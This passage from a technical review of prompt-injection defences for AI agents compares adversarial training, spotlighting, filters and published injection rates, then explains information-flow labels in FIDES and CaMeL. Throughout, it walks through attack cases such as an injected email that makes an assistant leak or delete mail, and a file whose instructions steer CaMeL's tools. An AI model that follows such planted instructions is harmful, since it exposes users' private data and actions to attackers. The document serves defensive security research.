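Shim and colleagues stress that their attacks need no prompt injection. This is true of the technique, since Emily never tells the agent to ignore its instructions, and answering other people's requests is part of the agent's job. Whether the attack violates integrity depends on how broadly one defines integrity. Emily leaves the agent's plan intact but manipulates its judgment about the kind of request it is handling, which Qu and colleagues would count as a failure of judgment integrity. The split-channel attack is close to an ordinary injection because it plants instructions on a page for the agent to find. The example of the colleague's medical treatment is a clearer case of confidentiality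 failing while integrity holds.

Shim and colleagues also claim that FIDES, the system built by Costa and colleagues, would be vulnerable to these attacks because it relies on the model to enforce its policies. But they didn't test FIDES, and Costa and colleagues write that the program, not the model, checks the labels before it runs a tool call.

### Is confidentiality harder to define than integrity?

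Evertz and colleagues argue that confidentiality is harder to measure than integrity. They write that integrity can be measured by departures from intended behaviour, whereas whether information is sensitive depends on the context. A tax office may need someone's social security number, but an online shop usually does not. Language models also paraphrase, so it can be unclear whether an answer still discloses the secret.

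This is a fair description of the tests they were comparing, because it is easy to check whether an agent carried out the attacker's task but hard to check whether a summary revealed too much. However, "intended behaviour" also depends on context. A coding agent should follow some of a library's installation notes and ignore others, and a reviewer should be persuaded by a paper's evidence but not by its boasts. Kim and colleagues note that the specific goals of integrity vary between kinds of agent.

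For both confidentiality and integrity, the hard part is deciding who should be allowed to read the data or influence the action. Evertz and colleagues made confidentiality measurable by choosing an easy case, a marked string that nobody should receive. The usual tests of integrity also use an easy case, an attacker's task that no user would want.

Searching for the exact string is the easy case, but it also misses many leaks. In the obfuscation attack, the agent never writes the secret itself, so the search would report no leak. Evertz and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives only a lower bound. Their argument shows that confidentiality is hard to define in full, but not that integrity is any easier to define.

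### Robust declassification

An agent that never released anything private would be safe but nearly useless. The user, for example, wants her assistant to tell the manager what is in her email. In information flow theory, declassification is a deliberate decision to release some secret data to a wider set of readers. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) describes robust declassification as a stricter form, in which attackers may see some of the secret information but cannot influence the decision to disclose it or the choice of what is disclosed.

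*Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) illustrates this with two short programs. Let s be a secret, p a public variable that anyone can read, and u an input that an untrusted party controls.

- p := s
- if u = 1 then p := s

The program p := s copies the secret into public view every time, whatever the attacker does, so it satisfies robust declassification. The program with the condition releases the secret only when the attacker sets u to 1, so it violates it. To write this down in simplified form, let R(s, u) be what the program releases. Robustness requires that

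R(s, u) = R(s, u′) for every pair of untrusted inputs u and u′.

In the running example, u is an email, and the assistant sends a summary to the manager if the email is ordinary but sends a private email to the attacker if it is the attacker's malicious one. The release changes with the untrusted input, so it isn't robust. The equation has the same form as the invariance condition for judgment and is just as hard to test. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025), which requires that attackers affect neither the timing nor the content of a release, notes that detecting such influence takes more than one run of the program, so a log of a single agent run can't show whether a release is robust.

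Robust declassification therefore rules out leaks caused by integrity failures, but not oversharing. An assistant that always includes the colleague's medical reason behaves like p := s and still satisfies robust declassification.

Language models make mistakes even when all their data is trusted, which weakens an argument by Costa and colleagues. They observe that if an agent may take consequential actions only on the basis of trusted data, it achieves a form of robust declassification even without a check on readers, because any forbidden release then happens in a trusted context and "can be assumed to be intentional". That assumption is reasonable for a conventional program that someone has written to release the data, but a language model may release it in error.

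The condition can also be too strict. A login page has to tell a stranger whether a guessed password is correct, so untrusted input affects what the page reveals. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) describes a robust password checker that resists repeated guessing by keeping the result of an untrusted guess from affecting the rest of the program. An agent that answers outsiders' questions has the same problem, since what it releases is supposed to depend on what they ask.

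The usual solution is endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat some untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose. Mark might confirm that Emily's request is genuine and let the agent answer it. But endorsed data can then influence later releases, and *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) can guarantee robust declassification only where no endorsement has taken place. Mark's approval should therefore cover one specific disclosure, because approving Emily as a source in general would let her word her next request however she likes.

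### Four cases

All four combinations can arise from the user's original request for a summary:

| Integrity | Confidentiality | Example | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | The assistant ignores the attacker's sentence and sends the manager a suitable summary | None needed, and a good defence lets the message through |
| Lost | Kept | The attacker's email makes the assistant delete the project emails | Limit what untrusted data can trigger, or ask the user before deleting |
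| Kept | Lost | The assistant tells the manager about the colleague's medical treatment | Check who may read each detail, and send only what the task needs |
| Lost | Lost | The assistant sends a private email to the attacker | Limit what untrusted data can trigger, or check the recipient before sending; either stops this leak |

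## How well do adversarial-input defences work, and what do they leave open?

An adversarial-input defence makes a model resist hostile content, or detects, marks or removes that content before the model acts on it. These defences improved a lot in 2026, and on several tests the best models now resist more than 99% of individual attempts. But attackers can often try many times, and an agent that ignores every injected instruction can still send a secret to the wrong person.

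*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) groups the defences by where they act. Model-level defences change the model during training, while input-level defences change only the text it receives.

### Training the model

A program can label a message as coming from the user or from a tool, but the label has an effect only if the model has learned to respect it. Developers teach this with examples in which a low-authority source contradicts a high-authority one. For instance, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the whole mailbox. The developer either trains the model to produce the correct summary, or shows it a correct and an incorrect response and adjusts it to make the correct one more likely. After enough examples, the model is less likely to follow instructions it finds in tool results.

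Training a model to rank instructions by source changes only how it tends to respond. The attacker's text still reaches the model, and the tools work as before. The method assumes that the program labels each source correctly and that real attacks are similar enough to the training examples for the training to generalise. A simple ranking also doesn't settle how to treat a library's installation notes that a coding agent needs to follow, because they arrive as a tool result, which is a less trusted source.

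Adversarial training gets its examples from an attacking model instead of a fixed collection. The attacking model writes an injection, the target model attempts a task with the injection somewhere in the task's data, and the developer trains the target on the cases where the injection worked. The attacking model then has to find new injections that work, and the cycle repeats.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained its attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the training two aims, strengthening resistance to malicious instructions and preserving the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks. Without the second aim, a model could learn to ignore everything in its emails, which would block every injection but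 leave it unable to summarise the emails.

Adversarial training covers more attacks than a fixed set of examples, but it still relies on real attacks being similar to those the attacking model found.

### Marking, repeating and filtering

Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text to help the model tell where it came from. In the running example, the program could put a special character between all the words of every email and tell the model not to follow any instructions in text marked this way. It could also encode entire emails, but this works only if the model can decode them accurately. Spotlighting assumes that the program can identify untrusted text and that an attacker can't write anything persuasive enough to overcome the marking.

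Sandwich prompting repeats the trusted task after the untrusted text. For example, after adding the emails to the prompt, the program adds a reminder that the user wants a summary for her manager. This assumes that an injection works largely because it is the last instruction the model reads.

Developers can add either method to an existing agent without retraining. But both leave the attacker's sentence in the prompt, so they depend on the model to ignore it.

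Filters try to remove hostile instructions from untrusted data. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe DataFilter, a separately trained model that receives both the user's request and the data, and deletes hostile instructions while keeping what the task needs. It needs the request because an instruction to install a package is hostile in a project email but normal in installation notes. Other sanitising methods inspect the data several times and rewrite, mask or remove whatever looks dangerous. Detectors flag suspicious text without changing it, and the program can then block the text or warn the model.

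Filters and detectors are built to catch attacks that look like instructions. They can't be expected to catch malicious data, such as a false account number in an email, which Kim and colleagues distinguish from prompt injection. A much stricter filter would also delete legitimate installation steps.

Companies usually combine several of these methods. Microsoft, for example, uses strengthened standing instructions, spotlighting and a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

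### Injection rates in 2026

AI developers publish injection rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and OpenAI published the one for GPT-6 Astra in September. An injection rate means little without the number of attempts, the kind of attacker and the safeguards in use:

| Model and setting | Attacks | Attempts | Success, safeguards off | Success, safeguards on |
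|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | Automated, tuned on earlier models | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Opus 5, operating a graphical interface | Automated, tuned on the test scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Opus 5, web browser | Written by professional testers | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | None in 129 scenarios |
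| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed set of 1,130 | Up to 15 | 0.2% on one attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed set of 1,810 | Up to 15 | Not tested | 8.5% within 15 |

The Opus 5 figures are for the model with extended thinking, meaning it reasons at length before it acts. Thinking doesn't reliably make attacks less successful. For the older Opus 4.8, it reduced the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding, but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

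In the coding and graphical-interface tests, the safeguards are what Anthropic calls probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, they also include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The classifier acts on what the agent tries to do, so the zero successes in 129 scenarios can't be attributed to input defences alone.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* interprets that zero generously. If the true success rate per scenario were 2.3%, a test of 129 independent scenarios would still find no successful attack about one time in twenty.

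Anthropic describes its tests as adaptive, meaning attackers refine their attacks by interacting with the model. This is only partly true of the coding test, where the attacker developed its attacks against earlier models and then used them on Opus 5. An attacker who could experiment on Opus 5 itself might do better. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which people attack the model live.

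Gray Swan, a security company, built its benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI developers. Participants in a competition attacked leading models across 28 scenarios, trying to make them steal data, destroy it, compromise a system or move money. Anthropic then tested Opus 5 on 1,130 of these attacks, which had worked well across different models. This is closer to an independent test than the others, although the developers published the results themselves. The set of attacks is also fixed, which Anthropic warns can give a false sense of security.

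On the same benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested these models through their public services, which may include safeguards, but tested the Claude models without any, so the results may understate Claude's lead. Opus 5's 2.0% can't be compared with GPT-6 Astra's 8.5%, because OpenAI used a different and larger set of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate was 27.0% on that set, against 20.0% on Anthropic's.

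OpenAI also reports an internal test with GPT-Red, in which the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% against Astra. This result probably overstates the models' resistance, because OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train them. TechRepublic reports internal rates of 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, so Luna looked slightly safer than Sol. The order was reversed on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Terra failed 30.4% of the time and Luna 43.9%. A model's resistance to one source of attacks is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to another.

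### From one attempt to many

Suppose that every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Attackers succeeded in 0.56% of coding attempts against Opus 5 without safeguards. At that rate, an attacker has a 5.5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 67% chance in 200 (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰), even though more than 99% of individual attempts fail.

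Attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios (32.5%), fewer than the roughly 27 that the formula predicts. The 8,000 attempts produced roughly 45 successes, many of them in scenarios that the attacker had already broken.

The test with a graphical interface shows this more clearly. Attackers succeeded about 15 times in 2,800 attempts, always in the same one of the 14 scenarios. Their success rate in that scenario was about 7.5% per attempt, which would give an attacker a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. All 200 attempts at each of the other 13 scenarios failed. The average of 0.54% doesn't describe any of the scenarios, and applying the formula to it would wrongly predict that attackers would break about nine of the 14 with 200 attempts at each.

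When some scenarios are weaker than others, applying the formula to the average rate overstates how many will eventually fail. The same pattern appeared in an earlier test of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent and the success rate constant, the figures would have been 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

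An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often on later attempts than on the first, and a calculation based on the first attempt would then understate the danger. An early attempt can also help the defender, if the user notices a strange email and blocks the sender. Sending exactly the same text again may add little to the attacker's chance of success, particularly if the model chooses its words with no randomness.

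An attacker who puts one injection on a public web page gets an attempt at every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each follows the injection with probability 0.2%, the expected number of compromised agents is 20, whether or not the agents fail independently. But if the agents all run the same model and do similar work, the actual number could be zero on one page and thousands on another.

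### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that, in tests, adaptive attackers have consistently got past published defences that mark untrusted text or try to detect instructions in it. The paper conjectures that persistent attackers will always be able to evade defences that rely on a model to separate instructions from data. This is unproven, and most of the evidence predates the models in the table. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

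An attack success rate of zero in one test may not last. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had failed in all 200 attempts. Five months later, attacks in Anthropic's coding test succeeded 7.03% of the time against the newer Opus 4.8. The attacks had probably improved, though the newer model may instead have been weaker.

A defence arguably doesn't need to be perfect to be worth having. At a success rate of 7.03% per attempt, an attacker needs about 14 attempts on average for one success, and at the 0.56% rate for Opus 5, about 180. These averages again ignore the differences between scenarios, but the attacker does need many more attempts. The user in the running example would probably notice 180 strange emails. Anthropic adds that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, while its test attackers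 could practise on the same scenarios it scored.

The newer models are also harder to attack through a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If that test had 14 scenarios, as Anthropic's did in July, those last two rates equal 11 and 8 broken scenarios, compared with one for Opus 5. The attacks may have changed between the tests, but only a large change would account for all of this improvement.

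These defences also keep the agent useful. A well-trained model can read any email, choose its next step based on what it has read, and use all its tools. The user doesn't have to approve every message. Stricter methods such as information-flow control give up some of this flexibility for firmer guarantees.

Checks on tool calls can't protect the integrity of a model's judgment, so often the only defence is a model that resists manipulation. But the tests in the table count harmful actions, so we can't infer from a low injection rate whether the model would fairly score a paper with exaggerated claims.

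*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that security must not depend on model robustness alone, although a more robust model reduces the burden on other defences. How much to rely on robustness should depend on how much harm a single successful attack could do. A failure rate of a fraction of a percent may be tolerable for an agent that summarises public news pages, but much less so for one that can empty a company's bank account, because the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

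### Why these defences protect secrets only indirectly

In the running example, the user's mail stays private if training or a filter makes the assistant ignore the attacker's instruction. Adversarial-input defences therefore protect confidentiality, but only by removing one cause of leaks.

Even if the defence works perfectly, the assistant may still tell the manager about the colleague's medical treatment. Spotlighting would correctly mark the colleague's email as data, and a filter would find no instruction to delete. None of these methods records who may learn about the treatment, so none can detect that the manager may not. The classifier in Anthropic's browser safeguards comes closest because it checks outgoing tool calls. But it estimates whether a call is dangerous, and a message to the user's own manager would hardly look dangerous.

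OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a set of workplace tasks that shows the difference. The tasks involved email, messaging, sales and project-management software, and OpenAI made them deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. The attacker-free equivalent of an injection here was the opportunity to make a mistake:

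| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with confirmation policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The confirmation policy specifies when the model must stop and ask the user, for example before certain messages or purchases. It made Astra less likely to carry out unauthorised transactions but didn't reduce data exfiltration. This makes sense if the model didn't detect that it was about to disclose anything, because a model asks for approval only when it detects that approval is needed.

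Astra's 4.3% in the workplace tasks isn't comparable with its 0.21% in the injection test, because OpenAI designed the workplace tasks to produce mistakes and ordinary use would produce fewer. Astra improved on its predecessor in both tests, so better training may well help with both problems. But a model that resists nearly every injection in one test can still disclose data in another.

### Does a defence that improves one property improve the others?

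Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, measured injection, leakage and misuse of tools separately, with the same defences each time. Their benchmark has three parts:

- **Injection:** the user asks for a summary of a document, and the document's footer tells the model to output a marker string.
- **Confidentiality:** the model receives records from two customers, and the user asks about only one of them. A planted comment tells the model to reveal the other customer's passphrase.
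- **Tool use:** the output of one tool tells the model to choose another tool, which the user's policy forbids.

Each part has eight attacks, and each attack has a harmless counterpart without the forbidden item. The models never produced a marker, passphrase or forbidden tool call in the harmless versions, so every failure came from the attack. Alpay and Alpay used two small models from the Qwen3 family, which gives 16 attacks for each defence in each part. Converted from their published rates, the numbers of successful attacks were:

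| Defence | Injection | Passphrase leaked | Forbidden tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Delimiters around untrusted text | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing the other customer's secrets | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Removing forbidden tool names | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| All of these combined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delimiters made the models somewhat less likely to choose the forbidden tool, but the number of leaks tripled. Some of that rise may be due to chance, since there were only 16 attacks. The filter worked perfectly in the tool-use part because it deleted any line that contained the name of a forbidden tool. It protected confidentiality much less well. A passphrase in a customer record isn't an instruction, so the filter never removed it, and the models still leaked it twice. Removing the other customer's secrets stopped all the leaks but didn't make the models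 less likely to choose the forbidden tool.

Alpay and Alpay explain the pattern by splitting the risk into two parts. Let q be the share of cases in which the forbidden item is still visible to the model after the defence has acted. The total risk is

R = q · p(open) + (1 − q) · p(closed),

where p(open) is the chance of a violation when the model can see the item and p(closed) is the chance when it can't. Delimiters leave everything visible, so q is 1 and the result depends entirely on how the model behaves. If a defence removes the passphrase in every case, q is 0, and the only remaining risk is that the model produces the same string by accident.

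This reasoning holds for larger models, but the numbers may not. The two models are tiny by current standards, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the attacks were fixed. The injection tests can't show that any defence helps, because the undefended models already resisted every attack. The combined defence was almost certain to get a perfect score, because it deletes strings that look like the benchmark's own secrets and replaces the names of forbidden tools. A real company's secrets don't come in such a recognisable format. Like Evertz and colleagues, Alpay and Alpay count a leak only when the exact string appears, so their leak figures are a lower bound.

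The benchmark shows that an average can hide a large increase in leaks. Adding delimiters raised the attack success rate across all three parts only from 37.5% to 43.8%, but the models leaked the passphrase three times as often.

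## How can labels on data enforce both properties?

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data an agent reads, passes the label on to whatever the agent derives from it, and checks the labels before the agent acts. Each label records how far the source is trusted, which protects integrity, and who may read the data, which protects confidentiality. The program around the model does the labelling and checking, so it can still block an action after an injected instruction has fooled the model. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft used this approach to build FIDES, a planner (the part of an agent that decides which tool to call next).

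### Two orders and their join

In the simplest scheme, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. Each pair has an order, written ⊑ and read as "may flow to":

- trusted ⊑ untrusted
- public ⊑ secret

Under the Biba rule, a trusted figure may go into an untrusted document, but an untrusted figure may not go into a trusted one. Under the Bell-LaPadula rule, public text may go into a secret file, but secret text may not go into a public one. A common notation for the two rules ranks both "untrusted" and "secret" high, because the system has to restrict what happens to data with either label.

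A full label is a pair, such as (untrusted, public) for a web page or (trusted, secret) for a payroll record. Data may flow from one label to another only if both halves allow it. Data labelled (trusted, public) can therefore go anywhere, while data labelled (untrusted, secret) can go only to places with the same label. Neither the web page nor the payroll record can flow to the other, because the web page is untrusted and the payroll record is secret.

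When an agent combines data from two sources, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. This is the lowest label to which both may flow:

(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret)

If a report draws on both the web page and the payroll record, the agent can't share it with outsiders, because the payroll data is confidential, and can't use it to justify a payment, because the web page is untrusted.

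Labels can also name people. The confidentiality half then lists everyone who may read the data, and the integrity half lists everyone who could have written it. Suppose that A, B and C may read one email, and B, C and D may read another. A summary of both may reveal parts of each, so only people with permission to read both may read it:

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

If the same two sets are the possible writers of the emails, any of the four people could have influenced the summary:

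{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

Combining data can only shrink the set of readers and enlarge the set of writers, so labels become more restrictive as an agent works.

Someone has to choose the labels. Costa and colleagues take an email's readers to be its sender and recipients, though one of them may have shared it more widely. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so the program has a basis for trusting email from colleagues. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, a later post by members of the same team, describes a simple rule for GitHub that labels content from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. Such rules can mislabel data. If a colleague pastes an attacker's text into an internal email, the text will get a trusted label.

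### The labelled agent loop

FIDES adds labels to the ordinary agent loop:

1. The user's request enters the prompt, normally with the label (trusted, public).
2. A tool returns a result with a label. There can be one label for the whole result or a separate one for each field, such as an email's subject and body.
3. The program adds the result to the prompt and updates the context label, which is the join of the labels of everything the model has read so far in the task.
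4. The model replies, and its reply inherits the context label.
5. If the reply requests a tool call, the program checks the call's labels against a policy before running it.
6. If the call passes, the program runs it. The result's label is the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and any data the tool read.

The fourth step treats every part of the prompt as having influenced the reply, because the program can't reliably determine which parts did. Costa and colleagues mention a less strict method, which finds the messages that influenced the reply and has the model answer again from those alone. The new answer can have a less restrictive label.

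The sixth step means that even a trusted database can return an untrusted result. If the agent has read an attacker's email, the attacker may have influenced what the agent searched for.

In the running example, suppose the mailbox contains a project update from a colleague, who copied in the manager, and the attacker's email. The program trusts authenticated mail from inside the company. The labels are then:

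| | Integrity | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague's update | Trusted | User, colleague, manager |
| Attacker's email | Untrusted | User, attacker |
| Context after reading both | Untrusted | User |

### Two policies

FIDES can enforce two basic policies. The trusted-action rule lets the program run a consequential action only if the tool call and all its arguments are trusted. The permitted-reader rule lets it send data only if the data's label lists every recipient as a permitted reader.

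The two rules stop different things:

| What the model has read | Requested action | Trusted-action rule | Permitted-reader rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the emails, including the attacker's | Send a private email to the attacker | Blocks | Blocks |
| All the emails, including the attacker's | Delete the project emails | Blocks | Allows |
| Only the colleague's email about her medical treatment | Tell the manager about the treatment | Allows | Blocks |
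| Only the user's request | Send the manager a reminder | Allows | Allows |

With only the permitted-reader rule, an attacker can still steer the agent, but can't make it send data to anyone who isn't permitted to read it. The trusted-action rule alone prevents an attacker from triggering a consequential action, but the model can still leak a secret by mistake.

Microsoft gives an example of such a mistake. Alex asks an agent to answer the unanswered emails in his inbox. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, only people allowed to read both may read its reply, and {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The program therefore won't send the reply to Marco unless Alex approves. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, he would be in both sets and the reply could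 go out automatically.

When both rules apply, the program sends a message only if no untrusted data influenced it and every recipient is allowed to read it. This is a strong guarantee, but many ordinary messages would fail one of the checks.

The same post includes a less strict policy for posting to a Microsoft Teams channel. The program posts the message if the context is trusted or if every member of the channel may read the content, and otherwise asks the user. This enforces robust declassification, because an injected instruction can't trigger a release to new readers. But a message needs to pass only one of the two checks, so the policy doesn't protect against honest mistakes. If a similar policy applied to email and the program trusted all internal mail, the agent could send Marco the sales figures.

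### How one email blocks the rest of the task

The trusted-action rule stops the attacker's message, but it also stops the user's summary to the manager. By the time the assistant requests that summary be sent, it has read the attacker's email, so the context is untrusted. The permitted-reader rule also blocks the summary. The manager could read the colleague's update, but the attacker didn't copy him on the email, so he isn't permitted to read everything in the context.

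Anyone who emails the user can therefore stop her assistant from finishing the task, even if the email contains no instruction, because the label depends only on who wrote it. The program will also block later requests in the same conversation, such as a request to book a train, because the email is still in the prompt.

Biba disliked this behaviour in his low-water mark policy, and here it applies to secrecy as well as trust. It is secure but makes the assistant much less useful. In tests by Costa and colleagues, a basic agent with these checks completed far fewer tasks in three of four settings.

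### Hiding values in variables

FIDES avoids much of this problem by keeping untrusted data out of the planner's prompt. When a tool returns data that would raise the context label, the program stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Data that wouldn't raise the label appears in the prompt. For example, the planner might see that the mailbox contains three emails and when they arrived, but see only variable names in place of their subjects and bodies.

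The planner can use a variable in a tool call without reading its contents. Just before the call, the program replaces the variable's name with the contents, which keep their own label. The decision to make the call can then be trusted even though one of the arguments is not.

This allows a more precise version of the trusted-action rule. The policy can require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient be trusted, while allowing the text to be untrusted. If the user asks the assistant to forward three emails to her manager, the planner can do it without reading them. An instruction in one of the emails would reach the manager as text but couldn't change where the message goes.

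Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent, because the same sequence of calls is correct whatever the emails contain. For other tasks, the planner has to know something about the data. FIDES lets it read a variable's contents, but this brings back the original problem, because the contents enter the prompt and raise the context label.

### Adding a quarantined model

An agent can forward emails without reading them, but a model has to read them to summarise them. FIDES gives this job to a quarantined model, which reads untrusted data but can't call tools. The program stores the model's answer in a new variable and treats it as untrusted. Willison proposed this division in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern.

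The running example now goes as follows:

1. The planner requests the project emails. The program stores their contents in variables, and the context stays trusted.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise the contents. The summary goes into another variable, labelled as untrusted and readable only by the user.
3. The planner requests a message to the manager, with the summary variable as the text.

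The attacker's sentence reaches only the quarantined model. That model may follow it and write an instruction to send the top email to an outside address, but the instruction is just text in the summary. The planner chose the recipient from the user's request and never received the attacker's email.

The message passes the more precise trusted-action rule but fails the permitted-reader rule, because the manager isn't permitted to read everything that went into the summary. Someone with the authority has to declassify the summary first. Arguably, the user already did this when she asked the assistant to send it to her manager. A policy like the one for Teams would accept her request, since the planner made the call in a trusted context. A more cautious program would show her the summary and ask before sending it.

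The attacker can still affect what the summary says. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary. Such an email could also supply a false delivery date. A stricter policy could require the text to be trusted too, but then the assistant couldn't send a summary of outside email. The quarantined model might also mention the colleague's medical treatment, and a policy that accepts the user's request as permission would still allow the summary to be sent.

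### Limiting answers to a yes/no or a short list

Sometimes untrusted data has to affect which tool the agent calls. Suppose the user asks her assistant to check whether any email requests a meeting and, if so, to add the meeting to her calendar. The planner needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether there is a request, not the text of the email.

In FIDES, the planner can ask the quarantined model a question and restrict the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. The program enforces the restriction with constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing output outside a given format. If the answer is yes, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable, and passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

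The label also records the form of the answer. Forms are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a yes/no through a short list to free text. A choice from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a yes/no carries at most one bit and a choice from eight options at most three. As a form of endorsement, a policy can then allow a consequential action after the planner has read an untrusted yes/no but forbid it after the planner has read untrusted free text.

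A yes/no answer is too short to contain an injected instruction, but it can still be wrong. An attacker who gets a "yes" to the meeting question can put an unwanted event in the user's calendar. If the question is whether an invoice is genuine, a wrong answer could release a payment. Repeated questions also convey more information, since 20 yes/no answers can distinguish more than a million cases.

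Short answers can also release secrets. A yes or no to whether the colleague is having medical treatment reveals what she wanted to keep private. Limiting the size of an answer is a good defence against hidden instructions, but the policy must also depend on what the answer will decide and who will learn it. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it.

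### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL uses the same division between two models, but its planning model fixes the possible tool calls in advance. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it for a single agent, the planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools and environment. It then writes a Python program that contains the tool calls and any conditions on them. The program calls a quarantined model to summarise untrusted data or extract information from it. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which data each value depends on, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

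In the running example, the program would fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to the manager. If the program emails the manager only when there is a delay, an attacker's email can affect whether the message goes out. The attacker's email can't add a step to delete the mailbox, because the planning model finished the program before anything read the email.

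An attacker can still influence the values that pass through the program, so CaMeL also needs its policies. For instance, a policy can block an email that would send private data to someone who isn't authorised to read it.

The protection a fixed plan gives depends on how much the plan allows. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies switched off. One task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, so the file's author could choose the actions even though CaMeL kept to its plan. Two attacks on this task succeeded.

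CaMeL's design also assumes a single agent, and its protection can fail when one agent's output becomes another's instructions.

### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

The strongest standard for secrecy in this field is noninterference, which dates from 1982. It requires that secrets have no effect at all on what an outsider can observe. Let d₁ and d₂ be two possible states of the data, such as two versions of a mailbox, that differ only in their secrets. If F(d) is the result of running the whole system on d, noninterference requires that

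F(d₁) =ₗ F(d₂),

where =ₗ means that everything public is the same.

Costa and colleagues show that their labelled loop can enforce a weaker property, explicit secrecy. It considers only the path that a particular run followed, meaning the sequence of steps it took. If g(d) is the effect of that path on the data, explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

This prevents the agent from copying a secret into a public message, but the agent can still leak a secret through its choice of path. Suppose the assistant reads a private email from a colleague and sends a public newsletter to an outside contact only if the email mentions a takeover. The newsletter and the contact's address are both in variables with public labels, so a check on the arguments finds nothing secret. But a contact who knows about this arrangement can learn of the takeover when the newsletter arrives. Each path satisfies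 explicit secrecy, because sending the newsletter has the same effect whatever the email says, but the system as a whole violates noninterference.

Costa and colleagues accept this weakness because noninterference would be too restrictive. Once an agent had called a tool that might read a secret, it could hardly call any tool with a publicly visible effect. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for smartphones, make the same compromise. Explicit secrecy also does not cover what an observer could learn from timing or the length of network messages.

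To steal a password this way, an attacker would need many such choices, each revealing one more bit. The trusted-action rule makes this difficult if it covers every tool whose effects the attacker can see, because the attacker's instructions then can't trigger calls to those tools. The danger is greater if the designers have exempted a tool that looks harmless, such as one that loads web pages.

### What the LLMbda calculus adds

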